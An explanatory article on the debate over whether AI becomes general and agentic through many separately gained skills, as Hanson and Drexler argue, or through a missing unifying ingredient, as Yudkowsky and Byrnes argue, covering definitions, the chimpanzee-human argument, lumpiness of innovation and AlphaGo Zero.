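# Arguments that AI gains generality and agency skill by skill

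## What it means for generality and agency to build up skill by skill

Piecemeal accumulation is the view that an AI system becomes general and goal-directed by gaining many separate skills, none of which accounts for most of the change. Its best-known defenders are the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who set out his version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Some opponents look for a unifying ingredient (the "secret sauce"), one algorithm, component or insight that turns separate skills into general competence. Others expect an integration threshold, a point at which existing abilities combine and performance rises abruptly across most tasks at once.

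If AI gains ability in small pieces, people can test each piece before the whole exists, which makes powerful AI easier to foresee. If the pieces come together at a threshold, tests run just before it may reveal little about what AI can do just after. Much of the disagreement, though, comes from the two sides using words differently.

### Skill, generality and agency

A skill is an ability to do one kind of task that we can measure separately from other abilities. Parallel parking is a skill, because an examiner can score it without knowing whether the driver can cook. For a machine, telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is a skill. We can define skills as broadly or narrowly as we like ("driving", "parking", or "parking on a hill"), so we can divide any ability into many skills. Evidence that an AI gains abilities one at a time therefore has to come from scores that change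 separately, not from a long list of skills.

Generality is competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A country doctor shows some generality when she treats a broken wrist and then a rash she has never seen before. In AI, the usual example is a foundation model, a single large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, such as translating, writing code and answering medical questions.

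Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, ranks systems by how far they generalise. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every position is at the bottom, because it never faces a new situation and so doesn't generalise at all. A classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs of a familiar sort shows local generalisation. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalisation. The top level is for systems that handle entirely new tasks sharing only abstract features with old ones, and he reserves "generality" for the human-centred version of that. Other definitions are easier to score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured over ten cognitive domains. It puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way there, with long-term memory storage among the worst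 gaps, but two scores can't show whether progress between them was smooth.

Agency means pursuing a goal over many steps by planning, acting, checking results and adjusting. Someone organising a house move shows agency when they book a van, discover on the day that the sofa won't fit through the door, and take the door off. A coding assistant shows it when it searches a program for a fault, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error and tries something else.

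Researchers have not settled on a definition of agency, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges. It adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, in which agents perform increasingly complex goal-directed actions across multiple domains with limited external control. This definition makes breadth and independence part of agency, but in practice a system can have one of the three without another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It has little agency because it can do little, yet it may have a great deal of autonomy if it runs calculations all day unsupervised. Similarly, a program that restocks one warehouse through long chains of orders has agency without generality, while a model that answers any exam question and then stops has generality without agency.

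Much of what looks like agency in current systems comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the loop as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Without a harness, the same model answers a question and waits for the next one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, points out that the intelligence a test credits to a model therefore depends on its harness. It recommends testing the whole system anyway, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and a test of the model alone would predict little about the product. The harness is hard to use as evidence in the dispute over whether AI gains generality and agency skill by skill, because one side can count a new harness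 as a single addition that lifts many scores and the other can count it as a dozen small ones, such as file search, a notebook and a test runner.

### Competence and learning ability

Competence is what a system can do now, and learning ability is how little data, time or computation it needs to gain a new skill. A retired pianist who plays forty sonatas from memory but can no longer memorise another has plenty of competence and little learning ability. A six-year-old who picks up a card game after watching two hands has little competence but learns quickly. Among machines, a chess engine has only competence, whereas a system that works out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from a few solved examples shows learning ability.

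Drexler argues that the word "intelligence" obscures the difference between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for the capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence, and the ambiguity does little harm because the two grow together in humans. But if a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, she might still solve problems brilliantly, and people would still call her intelligent. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence by releasing a fixed version of a system that performs without learning anything further. Similarly, reinforcement learning uses reward signals to shape a system's behaviour during training, and the finished system performs without them. Machines can also learn in ways that people cannot. A developer can pool the experience of thousands of copies, train on it centrally and distribute the result as a download.

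Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn either in training or "in-context", meaning from material they are given during a task. Such a model can follow a house style it has just read about and lose it by the next day. They list learning and memory as separate faculties, and hold that a robustly adaptive system should be able to retain what it learns.

Chollet makes the same distinction when discussing measurement. We can infer that a person who plays excellent chess has a good mind, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for machines. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess demands of people, including planning, search and several kinds of learning, and researchers hoped that a machine champion would need them too. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without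 that range of abilities. Its builders had learned how to make a chess machine, but neither the machine nor the knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

Chollet says a developer can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. His clearest example is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and, given a new situation, uses the response for the nearest one it has. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without getting any better at handling novelty. His contemporary example was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players at a version restricted to 16 of more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet concluded in 2019 that the deep-learning models of the time resembled his lookup table.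 His distinction between skill and the ability to handle novelty holds whether or not later models also resemble it.

He therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. The formal version keeps two objects apart. A "skill program" does the task, and its skill is its average score over all possible rounds of testing. An "intelligent system" writes skill programs, and intelligence belongs to the writer. The difficulty of generalising has a formula:

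GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

T is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and S is the shortest one that performs well enough on the test. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. If T already passes the test, it needs no changes and GD is zero. If T is no help in producing S, GD approaches one. A high score on a task whose GD is zero is therefore poor evidence of learning ability. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the formula is more useful for defining generalization difficulty than for measuring it.

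Not everyone accepts that intelligence is just the ability to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, grants that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's risks being so narrow that its benchmark measures skill at one class of abstract puzzle. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats capability as a stock and learning ability as a flow. It defines acquisition efficiency as the gain in useful structure divided by the work the system dissipates while learning. A deployed system that has stopped learning therefore has an efficiency of zero, but it keeps its stock and is as capable as before.

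The choice between these definitions changes how hard piecemeal accumulation is to defend. If generality means breadth of competence, the position is plausible almost from the start, because a system can gain breadth by adding skills. If generality means learning ability, the list of skills may not matter, because a strong enough learner could acquire them in bulk, and learning ability begins to look like the ingredient that opponents have in mind. Drexler accepts that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, but he counts that ability as one more capability, which a coordinated pool of AI development services could supply without any single system having it. It is debatable whether a pool that can build anything is still "piecemeal" in an interesting sense.

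### The argument in four steps

Stripped down, the case for piecemeal accumulation runs as follows.

1. Competence over many tasks requires many separately gained skills.
2. No single addition raises most of those skills by a large amount.
3. Agency is itself a bundle of such skills.
4. So generality and agency arrive in many small steps.

Few people have defended all four lines of argument in this form. Hanson is the main champion of the claim that no single addition accounts for most of the gain. An earlier version of the claim about many skills comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who, according to Chollet, saw the mind as a wide collection of special-purpose programs. Drexler treats differentiated services as central and agents as secondary. In a talk that Effective Altruism (2018) published, he said that agents "are not central, they are products." Support for the bundle view of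 agency comes mostly from recent taxonomies of AI abilities, whose compilers take no position on accumulation.

Foundation models challenge the claim that competence requires separately gained skills. One training run on broad data can raise hundreds of scores together, so being able to measure two skills separately does not mean that the system gained them separately. A defender can reply that the run succeeds because the data contain hundreds of different lessons. That may be right, but it is a claim about what happens during training, and it needs evidence about that process. Chollet thinks that both old views of the human mind, as a collection of special-purpose programs and as a blank slate that can learn anything, are probably wrong.

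The skill-by-skill view depends mainly on the claim that no single addition brings large gains on most skills, which can't be tested until "most" and "large" are given numbers. In a battery of 200 skills, an addition that improved ten of them enormously, or all 200 by one per cent, would be consistent with the claim. An addition that improved 150 of them by 50 per cent would contradict it.

Agency is easy to divide into parts on paper, but such a division is not evidence that a system acquires the parts one at a time. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) splits goal-directed autonomy into forming goals, planning and adapting, and persisting with a goal. It describes current systems' goal formation as largely confined to particular domains and their planning as brittle when the surroundings change. Burnell and colleagues group planning, inhibition and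 cognitive flexibility under "executive functions", the abilities behind goal-directed behaviour. They describe what systems accomplish and deliberately leave open how they do it. They also stress that the faculties interact and build on one another, which an advocate of an integration threshold could cite in support. Better evidence would be systems that have some parts and lack others, such as one that plans well but loses track of its goal after an hour.

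Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own. Skills could arrive together without a shared ingredient, for example because a developer has the money to train them all at once. One skill in the agency bundle, perhaps the ability to notice and fix one's own mistakes, could matter far more than the rest. A small gain in skill can also look large from outside, because an AI that can do all but one part of a job may fail at the whole job until it learns that last part.

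### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI progress often mix together what competence consists of, what form it arrives in, and how fast and in how many areas it grows. A hypothetical example shows how much these differ.

Even if a competence is made up of many separate skills, an AI may gain it gradually or all at once. Suppose a port wants software to run its freight office, and the job takes 200 skills, such as reading customs forms, quoting prices and rebooking a late ship, with no master skill among them. One supplier adds a skill a week and finishes in a little under four years, improving smoothly. A rival spends the same years collecting data, then trains all 200 skills in one run, so its software can do none of the job on Friday and all of it on Monday. Both products end up with the same skills.

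If the first supplier had an automated workshop that added a skill every hour, it would finish in just over eight days, still working one skill at a time and without any jump. Whether one port or forty end up with the software depends instead on whether suppliers sell their skills to each other or keep them.

The reverse is also possible. If a single learning routine underlies all 200 skills and engineers improve it slightly every month for fifteen years, progress will be slow and smooth even though it all comes from one unifying ingredient.

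The last of these matters is called takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A takeoff can be fast or slow, depending on how long it lasts, and local or global, depending on how many projects take part. Piecemeal accumulation is a view about make-up and shape, so people can hold it and still disagree about takeoff. Drexler thinks AI research could be fully automated without technological discontinuities, and that this automated research could improve AI very quickly.

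## The opposing claim that one missing ingredient unifies competence

People who reject piecemeal accumulation can accept that current AI systems improve skill by skill, but they deny that enough of these improvements will add up to general competence. They think AI still lacks a unifying ingredient, which might be an undiscovered learning algorithm, a small part that lets existing parts work together, or an ability to plan that underlies success on every hard task.

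### An undiscovered learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, makes a detailed case for a new algorithm in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models (LLMs), which developers train mostly on text, don't have. He thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, and that developers make up for the missing core with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

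On this view, the discovery would produce the first AI that can work out an unfamiliar field unaided, and a single design would be enough for every field. The system's ability to learn would jump, but it would still have to acquire competence in each field by studying it. If a user asked it about cryptocurrency, it might have no answer, spend a day reading and trying out code, and come back with more expertise than any human.

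Byrnes cites the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. He says that even people who doubt this should accept that the whole brain's algorithm has to fit in the genome. Humans used that one design, without modification, to develop farming, science, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

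The size of the genome is a weak argument that the brain's algorithm is simple. The genome has about three billion letters, or almost 800 megabytes at two bits each, which is enough to specify many special-purpose parts. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* also doubted that the genes contain the whole algorithm, because other machinery may build parts of it as the brain develops.

The uniformity of the cortex is better evidence, but the cortex may correspond to something AI already has. Another commenter thought that it does roughly what the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, does, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. AI would then lack counterparts to the brain's deeper regions, and developers could attach those to an LLM. A third noted that several rival designs match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that they all face the same limit.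 Someone replied that the whole approach could have that limit, as Byrnes would expect.

Byrnes's disagreement with the skill-by-skill view is clearest in his example of an AI learning to run a restaurant. He says people who expect LLMs to become fully general usually describe a project in which developers train the model further on emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human restaurateur learned the trade that way. Byrnes expects a future AI to just figure it out, much as a person with an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at using it within hours. A commenter saw no important distinction, since both routes end with an AI that can do the job. Byrnes answered that the project route is often slow or expensive, and impossible where the data don't exist. He is right that the distinction matters, because AI would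 still gain skills piecemeal if each one needed its own data project, even if AIs ran the projects.

He also expects the last stretch to be short, guessing that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that is clearly relevant to general AI to one far beyond humans. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, allows millions. He argues that an LLM becomes useful quickly by copying people, but a system that doesn't copy must learn from scratch, so most of the work comes before it does anything impressive. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far past that level took very little more. However, a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner after every round, whereas a restaurant or a laboratory gives slow and ambiguous feedback. His harder challenge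 to gradualists is to name a bottleneck that would let the new system do impressive things but still keep it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of work.

### Parts that work only once combined

*Missing gear for intelligence*, an entry in a personal wiki, distinguishes a "secret sauce", which would be a conceptual breakthrough, from a final missing part that may be small. Without that part, a system might have good memory, language and search that don't work together, so it does badly at most real jobs. Once the part connects these abilities, the system's performance rises on nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the idea that AI progress could be sudden, compares this to a machine in which a few simple gears make up 2% of the mass, but removing them can reduce performance by far more than 2%.

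The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls a related idea cognitive synergy. He thinks a general mind needs several kinds of memory and learning that help each other when one gets stuck. A system with most of them may therefore be able to do little of what a system with all of them could.

Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced a collection in which the research group AI Impacts examined arguments of this kind. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses half a word processor as its example of a precursor that nobody can use. AI Impacts doubts that AI will follow this pattern. If a finished system suddenly had a trait valuable enough to transform the economy, some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would also jump. Such jumps are rare. When it wrote, the group had verified about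 five cases in which one advance was worth more than roughly ten years of earlier progress.

AI Impacts also argues that incentives smooth out thresholds. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once bullets pass 500 metres per second, and current guns reach 100. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach the threshold, so buyers get a far better gun at a far higher price, and value for money hardly changes. *Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether this reasoning assumes that people know where the threshold is. It seems to, because manufacturers can't aim for a speed they have no reason to think special. In AI nobody knows which gear is missing, if any is, so the rarity of past jumps is the stronger part of AI Impacts' case.

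### Planning as the common core

Yudkowsky also holds that hard tasks share a search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Seemingly different tasks, such as designing a drug and winning an election, both require working out which steps would bring about a result and changing them when they fail. Before the threshold, a system has many skills that work only where its training prepared it. After it, the system has one planning ability that it can apply to every field it knows about. On this view, agency is the source of general competence, and the separate skills described earlier are only its visible effects.

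*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth the view that capabilities will jump sharply once AI becomes general. In the earlier essay *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when an AI understands how to do AI theory the way human researchers do. Byrnes thinks this emphasis is misplaced, because an AI that good at research would have got there through a competence that extends to every other field, and the important change would already have happened.

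Chess engines plan well but are not general, so planning cannot be the whole ingredient. A planner also needs a broad model of the world to search through, and that model could grow one subject at a time. If so, the planning core is a missing gear, meaning it becomes useful only once a great deal of separately gained knowledge is in place.

### The argument from chimpanzees and humans

All of these versions draw support from the same piece of natural history. In full, the argument runs:

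1. Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same design.
2. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, which left evolution little time to add many new mental abilities one by one.
3. Humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees, in almost every field.
4. So a small change, perhaps a single one, had a very general effect.
5. AI developers could come upon a similar change.

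*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage from the same early period of Yudkowsky's writing that is more modest than the argument's reputation. In it, he writes that the gap between humans and chimps "lightly suggests a critical threshold", where adding the last gear makes the machine far more powerful.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the history differently, to examine whether better minds become exponentially harder to make. If they did, each step in the human lineage should have taken far longer than the one before. Yet evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In a footnote he calls this "incredibly oversimplified" but says that a fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. The 2013 argument is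 about speed and doesn't depend on a unifying ingredient. The timetable would have been the same if every step had consisted of a thousand small improvements, so a defender of piecemeal accumulation can accept the argument.

If the brains are so similar, one obvious candidate for what changed is size. AI Impacts points out that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using a lot of it by the time AI nears human level, so size is an unlikely source of surprise. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes Wei Dai, a computer engineer, on a case that is harder for the skill-by-skill view to explain. He argues that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as an ordinary professor's, and could not have contained independent improvements to many modules. A few design tweaks might therefore produce a similar gain in AI. However,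 geneticists trace differences in human intelligence to very many variants with tiny effects, not to a single ingredient.

### Christiano's reply about selection

The best-known objection concerns the premise about time. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) that we can learn little from a few million years of evolution unless it was selecting for the ability to produce technology, science or culture. Evolution instead selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, which overlaps only slightly with what makes humans powerful. Evolution acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, and it doesn't select traits for their benefit to distant descendants. Simple changes could therefore have been available for a long time without evolution favouring them.

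AI developers do aim at usefulness, so Christiano expects them to make such changes early and usefulness to rise steadily. AI Impacts infers from this that anyone who optimised for human-like success could probably build agents with chimp-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

In his reply, Christiano accepts that a simple change to chimpanzees might have made them much better at technology, science and culture, but he disagrees that AI developers will leave such a change undiscovered until late. A unifying ingredient could therefore exist in biology without producing a jump in AI. *Secret sauce for intelligence* adds that researchers might already have found the ingredient, or might have found it early and had to wait until computing power was cheap enough to run it.

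Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, split the reply into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He put the probability at 50% that simple changes would make chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and at 30% that humans will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to their AIs. Christiano's argument depends on both. Ngo's main doubt is that researchers, like evolution, overlook useful changes. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, and Ngo suspects that nobody would have predicted the value of cultural learning for chimpanzees before seeing an example. Training also leaves most of the design to an optimiser that humans understand poorly. If developers train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalise, the optimiser may miss the same things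 evolution did.

Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* found this puzzling, because if no simple change would have helped chimps, the transition to humans really was sharp and Yudkowsky's inference holds. But Ngo also notes, in Christiano's favour, that a wild animal has to be competent at everything it needs to survive, while people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so a very incomplete system can still be worth a lot.

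### Culture as an explanation of the gap

The gap in achievement may owe less to individual brains than it seems. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known advocate of the view that humans succeed because they build up, over generations, knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. People with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. This is a problem for Byrnes's use of farming and rockets as evidence about the cortex, because achievement changed enormously while the brain stayed nearly the same.

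In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope contrasts humans with other animals, in which death wipes out what each generation has learned and only genes carry information forward. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of transmission lasts on average 1/(1 − *p*) links, counting the one that fails. That is 10 links at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small gain in copying accuracy therefore lets far more knowledge survive.

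This explains the gap without any leap in individual intelligence, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. Ngo considered why other species lack advanced culture. He assigned a 45% probability to the explanation that evolution didn't select for it directly, which favours Christiano's view. He assigned 40% to culture being of little use until an animal's other mental skills are good enough, and 15% to culture being too complex for such animals to acquire. Both of these explanations favour sudden progress.

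Byrnes also cites evidence for the brain's contribution. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, and he says an LLM with no grammar in its training data would not. A commenter countered with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which artificial agents sharing an environment developed symbols with interpretable meanings, though these are well short of a full grammar.

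Much of the cultural leap has already happened for AI, because LLMs learn from the written record of human culture. But a model that forgets what it learned in-context is like the animals Pope describes. If another such jump is coming, it might happen when AI systems can keep and share what each of them learns in use.

### What the two sides have conceded

Yudkowsky has qualified the gear metaphor. In remarks collected in *Missing gear for intelligence*, he notes that evolution can't literally have had a missing gear, because every ancestor had to be a working animal. He suggests that the final change may have involved reflection, meaning a brain that models or controls itself, or a change of motivation, such as greater curiosity. If it was motivation, he would not expect AI to show the same discontinuity, and would expect AI to be more effective at earlier stages than human history suggests,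 which is close to Christiano's prediction. He also counts culturally transmitted knowledge as an important gear, citing feral children, though he thinks such knowledge wouldn't take long to redevelop.

On the gradualist side, AI Impacts calls this an open question and lists findings that would change its mind, such as strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions. *Takeoff Speeds* accepts that abilities often appear abruptly while an optimiser trains a single network, and denies only that this happens to the field as a whole. *AGI is not a milestone*, a later essay from around the release of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, takes a firmer position, arguing that no capability threshold would lead to sudden impacts. That claim could hold even if ability jumped, provided that businesses were slow to use it.

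Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, though he lists exceptions including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also says he could be wrong about LLMs, and estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

In his most recent addition, from July 2026, he argues that the popular account of LLMs improving through a long series of algorithmic gains is somewhat misleading. Where it is true, he says, it is because LLMs rely so heavily on data and computing power, which brain-like AI would not. Smooth progress in LLMs therefore can't refute him by itself. Evidence against him would be an LLM-based system doing something he says such systems never will, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars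 in annual revenue with no human intervention.

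## Hanson's view of intelligence as many small tools

Robin Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that a system gets good at them by collecting many tools, each useful for only some of the tasks. He doubts that there is a missing ingredient to find. He argued this in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared, and they later published the debate as a book.

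Minsky had already set out a version of the idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind as made of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. A child building a tower of blocks uses one process to find a block, another to grasp it and another to put it in place. Minsky wanted to explain how a mind works, while Hanson, an economist, asks who could build one and how quickly.

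### Why Hanson sees no single place to improve intelligence

Hanson argues against the "local intelligence explosion", which he and Yudkowsky call "foom". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces his description of it. A small team with tiny resources by global standards finds a big innovation in AI architecture (the overall design of the software) and applies it to its own system. The improved system helps the team find more innovations, until it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

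In "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), Hanson parodied the intelligence explosion story by replacing intelligence with betterness. Someone discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it repeatedly to improve her health, her work habits and her grasp of betterness itself, until she can build a better business, win elections or raise a better army. Nobody worries about this, because things as different as good hair and good armies have no common cause to discover. Hanson thinks that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. He thinks it is very hard to improve many different abilities together, except by removing a handicap that weakens them all, such as a drug that leaves someone barely able to think.

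A reader on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, objected that "betterness" is too incoherent to have a theory, whereas intelligent behaviour could well depend on mechanisms that engineers can improve. One plausible mechanism is inductive inference, or drawing general rules from examples, which helps both doctors and cooks. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in his Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. Strength involves many muscles, but it is still a useful concept because people with strong arms usually have strong legs, since arm and leg muscles are similar and belong to the same body. Hanson could accept this, since he thinks that even independent mental modules would produce a common factor in test scores if each task used many of them. The betterness parody therefore shows only that a shared name doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism.

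He made a stronger argument, based on scale, in "I Still Don't Get Foom" (2014), an Overcoming Bias post responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought that a takeoff was more likely to last minutes to years than decades, and that a single project might end up ruling the world. Hanson replied that performing or innovating well across a wide range of tasks probably takes thousands of good modules. To out-innovate the world, a project would need much better versions of most of them, which he considered far beyond a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets.

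In a hypothetical system with 2,000 equally important modules, doubling the quality of one would raise the average quality by 0.05%. A team that doubled the quality of a different module every week would need about 38 years to get through them all. Meanwhile, everyone else would also be improving modules and selling them to each other.

Hanson then considered ways one project might escape this arithmetic. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps people outside the project almost as much as those inside it. Keeping innovations secret stops rivals from building on them, but it also deprives the project of revenue it needs to grow. A project could specialise in learning itself, but he thinks it would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He compared the whole idea to someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming and would involve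 iron and coal, and so imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expects the same of superintelligence, because "there's no one place to improve it".

One reader offered the shipping container as a counterexample. Malcolm McLean made the container the unit of transport for existing ships, trucks and ports, and world trade reorganised around it. The example is evidence against Hanson's claim that a broad gain requires thousands of better parts. It is weaker evidence against his claim about a single project, because other shipping companies could use containers too.

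His other post from that year, *Irreducible Detail* on Overcoming Bias, gives a reason to expect that no grand theory of intelligence exists. In several fields, well-established general theories imply that much detail will always be hard to predict. In thermodynamics, learning the exact state of a physical system is very hard. In finance, few people can often predict the returns of particular assets, because the ability would be worth a fortune. Hanson makes similar points about codes, future inventions and ecosystems, and then extends them to intelligence. He thinks human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules that work well in our universe but wouldn't work in every possible universe.

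Some of the examples support this conclusion better than others. A commenter noted that some of the systems have a fixed limit on prediction, while others change in response to whoever predicts them. Markets and codes are hard to predict largely because people try to keep them that way, so their unpredictability is little evidence about how complicated a mind has to be. Ecosystems are a closer parallel, since evolution filled both them and brains with detail. Even so, engineers don't necessarily have to put the world's irreducible detail into an AI piece by piece, since a simple learning method might pick it up from data.

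The philosopher Magnus Vinding has since defended a related position in essays. He emphasises that most of our ability to achieve goals lies outside any individual mind, in tools, institutions and other people's knowledge, so improving one mind removes only one of many bottlenecks.

### How lumpy is innovation?

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. If AI research is very lumpy, a team that makes a large advance could jump far ahead of everyone else. If it isn't, each team's discoveries are small compared with what all the other teams find in the same year. Hanson told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with an occasional larger one. He bases this on a large body of research about innovation in general, and thinks computer science has followed the same pattern.

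Hanson accepts some exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. In 2023 he wrote that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably came from a single underlying innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in history, and each time a large part of the existing world grew together. In the debate book, Hanson and Yudkowsky also discuss "UberTool", Hanson's imaginary company whose tools improve one another. Hanson pointed out that this kind of mutual improvement had rarely changed the growth of the world economy.

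AI Impacts has made the most extensive count of exceptions. By 2020 it had found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon of the First World War. The researchers looked mainly where they expected to find jumps, so the count shows that large jumps happen but not how common they are among ordinary technologies.

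In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. Important papers tend to collect more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have citations more concentrated on a few papers. Because researchers cite more in some fields than in others, we divide each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same discipline and year. In most disciplines the resulting ratios follow approximately the same lognormal distribution, in which most papers score below average and a few score far above it. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its distribution should have a fatter tail, but Hanson expected that it wouldn't.

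He gave no figures for machine learning, so this was a forecast. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because researchers are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations. The curve may therefore reflect their citing habits more than the size of their discoveries. Hanson himself soon noted that if citations depend on a paper's rank within its field, rather than on the size of its advance, every field would produce the same curve no matter how lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

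A reader's example of the first nuclear bomb shows that small innovations can also act like Yudkowsky's missing gear. Many small improvements added nothing to the maximum yield of a nuclear device until the first working bomb raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson therefore also has to claim that half-finished AI is useful, so that each small innovation helps as it arrives.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

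In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The previous version used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it first learned from expert games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network with no handcrafted features and learned entirely by playing against itself. It passed the best humans after three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo.

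Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence against Hanson. As he understood Hanson's view, accumulated human knowledge should prevent rapid gains, and adapting AI to any field should require components from many specialised companies. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got a better player, with a design simple enough to need few components from anyone else. Yudkowsky also stressed that programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against this.

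Yudkowsky granted that Go's fixed rules allow a program to practise against itself, but noted that humans had still taken centuries to learn the game. He challenged Hanson's side to write down the assumption it now depended on, that the wider world is full of facts that even a very fast AI couldn't absorb quickly, although people learn them from each other all the time.

Hanson replied that he had never claimed people had already found all the simple, general tools. Programs that sort lists have long been better than humans, and so has linear regression, which makes predictions by fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that the programmer's main difficulty is managing this complexity. He thought the best evidence about general AI would be the complexity of systems that already have broad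 abilities, of which the human brain is arguably the only example.

The following year he added a statistical argument that a single big advance in AI shouldn't much change our estimate of how lumpy AI research is. One terrorist attack as large as 9/11, or one big earthquake, likewise shouldn't much change our estimate of how such events vary in size. Two big AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

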